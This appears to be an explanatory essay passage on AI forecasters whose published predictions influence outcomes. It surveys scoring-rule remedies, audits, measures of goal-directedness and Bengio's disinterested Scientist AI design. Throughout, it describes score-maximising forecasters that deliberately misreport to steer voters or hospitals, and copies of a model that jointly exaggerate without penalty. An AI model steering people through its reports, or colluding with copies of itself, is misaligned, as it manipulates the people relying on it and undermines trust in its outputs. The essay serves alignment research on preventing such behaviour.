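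Suppose a second forecaster truthfully reports a 20% risk if care is given, and each forecaster earns its own score minus the other's. The hospital acts on the more favourable forecast for each option, so it gives the care. The honest forecaster then beats the liar by (0.95 - 0.20)^2, or about 0.56.

The theorem extends this to any number of actions and two or more forecasters, each rewarded with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. The decision maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Hudson proves that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities.

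The proof starts from the fact that every forecaster's expected score is zero in equilibrium. If someone's exaggeration got a bad action chosen, a rival could gain by reporting the truth about that action without changing the decision. If someone understated the best action, a rival could gain by reporting the truth and getting it chosen. Either gain contradicts the expected score of zero. Forecasts for actions not taken can remain somewhat inaccurate because they are not scored. A companion theorem shows that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones rule out both kinds of misreporting, and Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

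To test the idea, Hudson trained small models in an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences favoured the actions that looked best given the forecasts. Hudson deliberately let each model learn during training how its forecasts changed the decision, so it had every opportunity to steer the decision.

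Without the zero-sum objective, the models became the most accurate about the actions chosen, because they pushed the decision maker towards predictable ones. Their accuracy over all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. With the zero-sum objective, both kinds of accuracy increased, and utility kept rising after it had levelled off for the other models.

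A second experiment began with models that had already learned to steer. Pitting a model against an exact copy of itself worked about as well as removing the influence of its forecasts from training, because identical reports cancel the steering term in the derivative and leave what a stop-gradient would leave. Randomly disabling parts of the network to create two slightly different versions of a model, then pitting them against each other, removed the steering faster and more thoroughly. Hudson speculates that this led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions. These are toy models, and Hudson names tests on real data as the next step.

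The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one knows more than its rival, their reports differ and their stakes in the outcome no longer cancel. Suppose the first forecaster has a private poll that puts the fixed point at 0.8, while its equally prominent rival reports 0.7. With an influence of 0.3, the first forecaster reports 0.8 and the measure's chance of passing is 0.785, a misreport of 0.015, compared with 0.051 if it were rewarded only for its own score. The forecaster also scores 0.2 more if the measure passes than if it fails, so it has a reason to campaign for the measure.

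Hudson considers this less of a concern when both forecasters are part of the same model, and the version with disabled parts showed no dishonesty. But two copies of one model may choose their reports together. Each scores zero whenever their reports match, so the scoring rule gives them no reason to be accurate. If they had even a small outside stake in the vote, they could exaggerate together without lowering their scores.

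### Making misreports expensive

For a lone forecaster, another remedy is a rule that keeps g(p)/g'(p) small, since the misreport is the influence times this ratio. The ratio is constant if the stake grows exponentially:

g(p) = e^(Kp), so g(p)/g'(p) = 1/K.

The misreport is then a/K whenever the best report is strictly between 0 and 1. With an influence of a = 0.3 and K = 30, the forecaster in the ballot example reports 0.714 when the measure's chance is 0.704, whereas it reported 0.85 under the quadratic rule. Oesterheld and colleagues use rules of this kind to prove that an organiser can make the misreport as small as desired for events with two outcomes and a known limit on influence.

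However, the rewards become very uneven. With K = 30, an error that costs the forecaster $1 when the true probability is 0.3 costs about $163,000 when it is 0.7. A symmetric version, with a stake of (e^(K(p - 0.5)) - e^(-K(p - 0.5)))/2, keeps the same limit on the misreport and is less uneven, but a small error still costs about 200 times as much at 0.7 as at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some unevenness of this kind is unavoidable, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted misreport shrinks. They expect that an AI model trained with such a rule might forecast much less well in the range where the penalty for errors is small.

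The exponential rule also strengthens the preference between accurate forecasts. In the impressionable town with K = 30, the expected score from an honest 0.9 is about 26 billion times that from an honest 0.1. The forecaster publishes a nearly perfect forecast but has a very strong preference about which one it is. Under the symmetric version, the forecaster is indifferent between 0.1 and 0.9 but would do a great deal to avoid an even chance.

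With three outcomes, such as pass, fail and postponed, even the limit on the misreport no longer holds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for a given limit on influence, there is some size of error that no proper rule can prevent, and that for weak influence this error is at least proportional to the influence. Roughly, two-outcome reports lie on a line, and the stake can grow steeply all along it. Three-outcome reports fill a triangle, which always contains directions in which an honest forecaster's expected score hardly changes, and the rule can't penalize errors in those directions enough relative to the stake. Scoring the three outcomes as separate yes-or-no questions doesn't avoid this result, because the sum of the three scores is itself a proper rule for three outcomes.

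### Audits

Chan adds a penalty for being caught. The chance that an audit fails the forecaster grows with the distance between its report and the event's original probability, and failure costs it c. If the chance of failure is the square of that distance, the best report in the ballot example under the quadratic rule is

p = 0.7 + 0.2a/(1 + c - 2a).

| Cost of failing an audit | Best report when a = 0.3 | Misreport |
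|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.7006 | 0.0004 |

No finite penalty brings the report to exactly 0.7, because a slight exaggeration has almost no chance of failing the audit but still gains something through steering. Chan's proof that the original probability is generally not the best report under a strictly proper rule holds however large the penalty is. The score also still gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, so even a heavily audited forecaster benefits if the measure passes and would campaign for it if that were easy enough.

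Paying the forecaster a fixed amount and keeping the audit removes both problems. The forecaster then gains nothing from the outcome, and its best report is the original probability. Chan compares this with giving a human expert a salary and a penalty for misreporting. An outside stake still distorts the report. For example, with an influence of 0.1, an outside stake of 1 and an audit cost of 1, the shopkeeper would report 0.75.

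The audit is the weak point, because its chance of catching a misreport depends on the event's original probability, which the organiser hired the forecaster to find out. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Investigators could demand a firm's internal documents and compare its private estimate with the published one, but Chan finds it unclear how anyone would impose the penalty on an algorithm. The audit can also discourage accuracy. With complacent voters, a salaried forecaster does best to publish the original probability of 0.7 instead of the accurate 0.675.

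## Whether steering for a score counts as having a goal

Suppose a forecaster with an influence of 0.3 reports 0.85 instead of 0.7 because the higher report scores better, and this raises the ballot measure's chance of passing from 70% to 74.5%. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the forecaster has the goal of getting the measure passed, partly because they mean different things by "goal". The word matters because it affects what people expect the forecaster to do when it gets more readers or finds another way to affect the vote.

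### Predictors without preferences about the world

*FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023), by the forum author porby, gives the best argument that a predictor has no such goal. It calls a system *goal agnostic* if we can't describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser. The system may still maximise a utility function, but the function values only giving the right output for each input. Since the system fully controls its output, it has no reason to act on anything else.

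The word "unconditional" allows the system to imitate people who have goals. A predictor can continue the record of a chess game by choosing strong moves, as a player who wanted to win would, without wanting anything when the input isn't about chess. porby argues that training favours this kind of separation. Suppose a model learns to predict both ordinary chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If the wish to lose pieces affects its predictions of ordinary games, those predictions get worse and training corrects them. With enough different games, authors and computer programs to predict, almost no preference about the world could help with all of them.

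A predictor might still acquire a general preference for predicting well. porby distinguishes wanting to predict well from merely being a mechanism that does so, and proposes testing whether the system makes some predictions in order to improve later ones. A language model could do this only by distorting an earlier prediction. In ordinary training, that would worsen its score on the earlier prediction, and no later benefit would make up for the loss. Training that rewarded the number of correct predictions over a whole episode would allow the distortion. This is close to the difference between a forecaster that matches its report to the world and one that maximises its score.

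In the ballot example, a forecaster without influence fits the definition. It reports 0.7, and even a bonus for passing wouldn't change that. At an influence of 0.3, the matching forecaster still reports 0.7 and fits. The score-maximiser doesn't fit, because it chooses 0.85 to influence voters, who are part of the outside world.

porby does consider predictions that influence what they predict, and concedes that in principle they give a predictor freedom that training doesn't constrain. But porby thinks the input will almost always contain enough information to narrow the choice. In an informal demonstration, ChatGPT had to guess its own answer. Eight runs gave five different words, with "mirror" three times and "consistency" twice. porby's conclusion is that a model would consistently pick harmful self-fulfilling predictions only if something had already bent it a long way in that direction.

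This answer deals with the impressionable town, where 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate. The details of the question would determine which one a predictor without goals reports, although the report would still affect the town. The answer doesn't cover the ordinary ballot example, where an accurate predictor can only report 0.7 and the score-maximiser gives up accuracy to report 0.85. Goal agnosticism therefore describes one kind of forecaster well, but we can't assume that every forecaster with a proper scoring rule is of that kind.

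### Buying at a loss

Treutlein, Hudson and their co-authors reach the opposite conclusion about score-maximisers. They argue that such an oracle essentially acts like an agent, because it tries to shape the world just as a reinforcement-learning agent does. They compare the forecaster to a trader who has bought contracts that pay out if the measure passes. The trader now wants it to pass, and may buy more contracts at a loss if doing so makes passing more likely.

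In the ballot example, under the quadratic rule, raising the report from p by a small amount d has the same effect on the score as buying 2d contracts at a price of p, where each contract pays 1 if the measure passes. A report of 0.5 corresponds to owning no contracts, and moving from 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to buying 0.4 of them. Moving from 0.7 to 0.85 means buying another 0.3 at an average price of 0.775. After publication these are worth only 0.745 each, so the forecaster expects to lose 0.009 on them. But the 0.4 contracts it already owned are now worth 0.045 more each, a gain of 0.018. Its net gain is 0.009, which equals the advantage of reporting 0.85 over 0.7.

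The forecaster accepts a loss on the last contracts only because buying them changes the vote. This is good evidence of agency, since a system that only described the world would have no reason to make a losing trade, but it doesn't show exactly what the agent wants. The trader in the comparison wants money, and wants the measure to pass only while it owns the contracts.

### Acting differently when actions have different effects

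*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions influenced the world differently. The score-maximiser fits this definition because it reports 0.7 when its influence is 0 and 0.85 when its influence is 0.3. It fits even while nobody reads its reports, provided that it would change them if people started reading them.

Taken literally, the definition can also include a forecaster that aims only to be accurate. A matching forecaster with complacent readers lowers its report when the report will be published, but only to keep it correct. In the ballot example, the accurate report is 0.7 however much influence the report has, so only the score-maximiser changes its report.

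We also have to decide which system we are asking about. A finished model that always publishes 0.7 wouldn't adapt if voters started to follow forecasts more closely. But the company that owns it might retrain it to earn a better score, and then the model and the company together would adapt.

### Measuring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, noting that the approach of Kenton and colleagues only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, quantifies how much attributing goals helps with that prediction.

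An investigator first draws a causal model of the system, showing which variables affect each other. She then picks a decision and a utility function that the decision might serve. She works out how a system with that utility function would behave at each level of success, from the worst possible to the best. For each level she uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, to avoid assuming anything else about the system. Finally, she finds the level whose behaviour best predicts what the system actually does, and compares those predictions with random guessing.

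Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move averages -0.50, compared with -0.69 for random guessing. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. It would be 0.69, the highest possible with two options, if the mouse always found the cheese, and 0 if the mouse moved at random.

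MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards a utility function it can't affect. So a forecaster with an influence of 0 has zero goal-directedness towards the measure passing, whatever it reports and however large its bonus. It can still affect its score, because its score depends directly on its report.

To apply the measure at an influence of 0.3, suppose the forecaster works in two equally common kinds of town, one where the accurate report is 0.7 and one where it is 0.3. In each town it can report accurately, 0.15 too high, or 0.15 too low. With three options, the measure can be at most 1.10. The table compares three possible goals and adds a campaigner who always reports 0.15 too high.

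| Forecaster | Goal: the measure passes | Goal: the likelier result happens | Goal: a high quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, influence 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Accurate, influence 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Score-maximiser, influence 0.3 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Campaigner, influence 0.3 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.02 |

At an influence of 0, we can predict the forecaster perfectly by assuming that it wants a high score, but assuming that it wants some result in the vote doesn't help. At an influence of 0.3, the score-maximiser reports 0.85 in the first kind of town and 0.15 in the second. If we assume that it wants the measure to pass, we predict half of these reports correctly and get the other half backwards, which is no better than guessing. If we assume that it wants the more likely result to happen, we predict all of them.

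MacDermott and colleagues count working against a goal as much as working for it, so the choice of situations can change the verdict on a forecaster. If the investigator looked only at towns where 0.7 is accurate, and allowed only reports of 0.7 and 0.85, a forecaster that always reported 0.7 would get the maximum value and look as if it were determined to defeat the measure. Adding the second kind of town and the option of a report that is too low corrects this.

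The measure also ignores how much the system achieves. Multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the result, so the campaigner in the last row would still get 1.10 if its influence were only 0.001. If its influence were 0, the measure would drop to zero, even if the campaigner believed voters were reading every report and was trying hard to persuade them. An assessor who wants to know what a forecaster is trying to do should therefore apply the measure to the influence the forecaster believes it has.

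### Means and ends

The score-maximiser with an influence of 0.3 wants the measure to pass as a means to a better score. We could confirm this by having the organiser announce that it will ignore the vote and settle the question by tossing a coin weighted to give "pass" 70% of the time. A forecaster that wants only a high score would then report 0.7 and have no reason to influence the vote. A campaigner who wants the measure to pass for its own sake would keep campaigning.

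The forecaster may have a goal even if the vote is only a means to something else. Many ordinary goals, such as passing a driving test, are means to something else, and people pursue them with great determination. Observers may not be able to tell whether a system is pursuing something as a means or as a final goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a final goal only through an intermediate result, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final goal. In their example, an agent with a goal for next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow.

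The theorem applies to the shopkeeper who would profit from the tram line. Her report affects the value of her shop only through the vote, so she is at least as goal-directed towards the vote as she is towards that value. The theorem doesn't apply to the score, because the report also affects the score directly. The score-maximiser in the table can therefore have 1.10 for the score and 0 for the measure passing.

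Whether a forecaster treats the vote as a means or an end matters to the organiser, who can change the scoring rule so that influencing the vote no longer raises the score. That would remove the reason to influence the vote for a forecaster that cared only about its score, but not for one that had come to want the measure passed for its own sake.

### Changing sides

A campaigner keeps supporting the measure after a bad poll, but a score-maximiser under the quadratic rule may switch sides. Suppose its influence is 0.3 and it believes the only accurate report is 0.51. Its best report is then about 0.518, which slightly helps the measure. If a new poll lowers the accurate report to 0.49, its best report falls to about 0.483, which works against the measure.

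This forecaster consistently favours the result that is already likelier, so we can describe it as having the stable goal of making the vote predictable. It would be misleading to say that its goal is to get the measure passed, even on days when it is helping the measure. Wanting a predictable vote is also a preference about the world. A forecaster that made close elections less close everywhere would have a large and regular effect on politics without favouring any party. With a big enough bonus for the measure passing, the forecaster would support it in every town, and the campaigner's goal of getting it passed would then describe the forecaster well too.

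The forecaster also differs from a campaigner in how much accuracy it will give up. By reporting 0.85 instead of 0.7, it loses 0.011 in expected score through inaccuracy and gains 0.020 because the vote becomes more predictable. Reporting 1 would raise the measure's chance of passing further, to 79%, but the forecaster's expected score would fall back to 0.79, the same as for the honest report. It therefore reports 0.85, whereas a campaigner who cared only about getting the measure passed would report 1.

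We learn more by giving the forecaster another way to reach the same end, such as canvassing. A forecaster that understood its stake in the vote would canvass if canvassing were easy enough.

Another forecaster might report 0.85 only because it had learned by trial and error that exaggerating raises its score. It might have learned nothing about the voters' role, and would not canvass if given the chance. The two would publish identical forecasts, but "goal" describes the first much better, because it lets us predict what that forecaster will do with new opportunities. If the second forecaster lost its readers, it might go on exaggerating until it learned from its scores to stop.

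### Fitting a utility function to anything

A sceptic can object that talk of goals is empty, because we can describe any behaviour as maximising something. A forecaster that reports 0.85 maximises a utility function that gives 1 for reporting 0.85 and 0 for anything else. But we can use the same method to describe a campaigner as caring only about its outputs, so the objection undermines the claim that a predictor has no goals as much as the claim that it has them.

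porby raises the same problem for goal agnosticism, and agrees that a utility function without any mention of the world isn't enough to show that a system is goal agnostic. The test runs the other way: the system qualifies only if we can't describe it as having unconditional preferences about the world. porby also requires the description in terms of inputs and outputs to be among the simplest ways to describe the system.

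Describing the score-maximiser without mentioning voters would take a separate entry for every level of influence: a report of 0.7 at influence 0, 0.725 at 0.1, 0.85 at 0.3, and so on for every possible town. It is simpler to say that it reports whatever earns the highest expected score, given how voters respond, and this description also predicts new cases. The simplest description of the matching forecaster is that it reports the probability that will be correct after publication. That description also involves voters, but it doesn't say that the forecaster prefers any way of voting.

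MacDermott and colleagues limit the sceptic's freedom by making the investigator name the variables that the goal concerns. If the only variable is whether the measure passes, a utility function can only represent wanting it to pass, wanting it to fail or not caring. None of these predicts a forecaster that always chooses the accurate report from the three options in the table, so no choice of utility function can raise its goal-directedness towards the vote above 0. This limit weakens as the investigator adds variables, because a goal that depends on every detail of the town can fit almost any pattern of steering. Such a goal should have to predict the forecaster's reports in towns that the investigator hasn't yet examined.

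### Dispositions without influence

The two definitions give different results for a score-maximiser that has no influence now but would steer if it had some. Kenton and colleagues' definition counts it as an agent because of what it would do with influence. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives it zero goal-directedness towards the vote because it cannot affect the vote.

We often say that a thing has a disposition even when nothing has triggered it. For example, a glass is fragile while it sits safely in a cupboard. But being disposed to do something isn't always enough for a goal. Most people would whistle for a million dollars, but we wouldn't say they all have the goal of whistling, because someone would have to give them a new incentive to do it. A prisoner who would walk out if a guard left the door open is different, because he already has a reason to leave and lacks only the opportunity.

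The score-maximiser resembles the prisoner. Its score already gives it a reason to prefer a predictable vote, and gaining readers would only give it a chance to act on that preference. The matching forecaster has the same scoring rule but isn't disposed to steer, so we need a test for steering, or other evidence about how a forecaster chooses its reports, before we attribute that disposition to it.

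Whether we should call this disposition a goal depends partly on how easily the forecaster could get a chance to act on it. A weather forecaster might make it rain to protect her score if she could, but she can't, so nobody needs to plan for it. An election forecaster may gain a million readers in a week, and its forecasts could then affect the vote. It would be a mistake to conclude that it has no goals about the vote just because its past forecasts had no effect.

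### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues want to build a predictor that lacks this disposition altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out their proposal, called Scientist AI. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and opportunities to affect the world (affordances). Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its designers would avoid giving it goals and would greatly limit its opportunities to act. They concede that agentic behaviour could still arise in subtle ways. A forecaster with readers already has opportunities to affect the world through them.

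In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues distinguish between honestly predicting what agents will do and being an agent that makes predictions to influence outcomes. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. They would train such a predictor on a fixed dataset to approximate the probabilities that Bayesian reasoning would give. Training must not reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change doesn't improve its training objective.

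The predictor would still account for the effect of forecasts on votes, but it would not choose which forecast to publish. In the ballot example, it would estimate the measure's chance of passing at 0.745 if a newspaper published 0.85, and at 0.7 if the newspaper published 0.7. Separate code, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, would look for a number that the predictor would still give if that number were published, and so would publish 0.7.

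In the impressionable town, both 0.1 and 0.9 pass this check, so the scaffold has to choose between two outcomes, which it does in code that people can read. Bengio and colleagues require it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower predicted risk of a specified harm. They acknowledge that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't.

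If no forecast would be accurate, the scaffold can publish one that comes as close as possible. In the stylised Covid-19 example, that forecast would be 0.5, which lets the epidemic happen. The design's guardrail withholds a forecast that would raise the risk of harm too much compared with publishing nothing. But if policy makers would also do nothing without a forecast, publishing 0.5 wouldn't raise the risk, so the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues note that their analysis assumes publishing nothing is the safe option.

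They also give a mathematical condition for disinterest. Roughly, if the predictor's starting assumptions treat some future outcomes as equivalent, swapping those outcomes must swap its answers in the same way and change nothing else. Their example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, with the published forecast setting the chance of moving up. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is accurate once published, so a predictor could push the number towards a particular target without being wrong. The condition prevents it from pushing towards +10 from every starting point, because it would also require the predictor to push equally towards -10.

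However, Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor that always pushed the number towards 0 would satisfy the mirror-symmetry condition, because 0 is its own mirror image. By the same reasoning, a predictor that pushed the number away from 0 on both sides would satisfy it too. Pushing away from 0 resembles a preference for predictable votes, which also treats passing and failing alike. To exclude that preference, the design has to rely on its other requirement, that training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its forecasts.

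The main safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that fit the training target about equally well, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share, as a factor. They argue that both numbers should be small, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors, but neither can be computed directly in practice. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could cause a disaster only if the predictor wrongly approved 10,000 separate replies. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the chance that a predictor made all of them would be 10^-20000.

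The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters for steering because a forecaster could exaggerate in 10,000 towns through a single habit of moving every report a little further from 0.5, without 10,000 separate accidents. Such a habit could be much more common among imperfect predictors than an elaborate plot, although it would usually do less harm. An argument from rarity is therefore less reassuring about steering than about the disasters that Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

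The design also restricts what developers can do after training. They may add the results of published forecasts to the training data for a later version, as ordinary records of what happened. In the ballot example, retraining on such records leads back to a report of 0.7. But developers may not choose between versions by comparing the versions' errors on forecasts that people have read and acted on, because this can favour steering.
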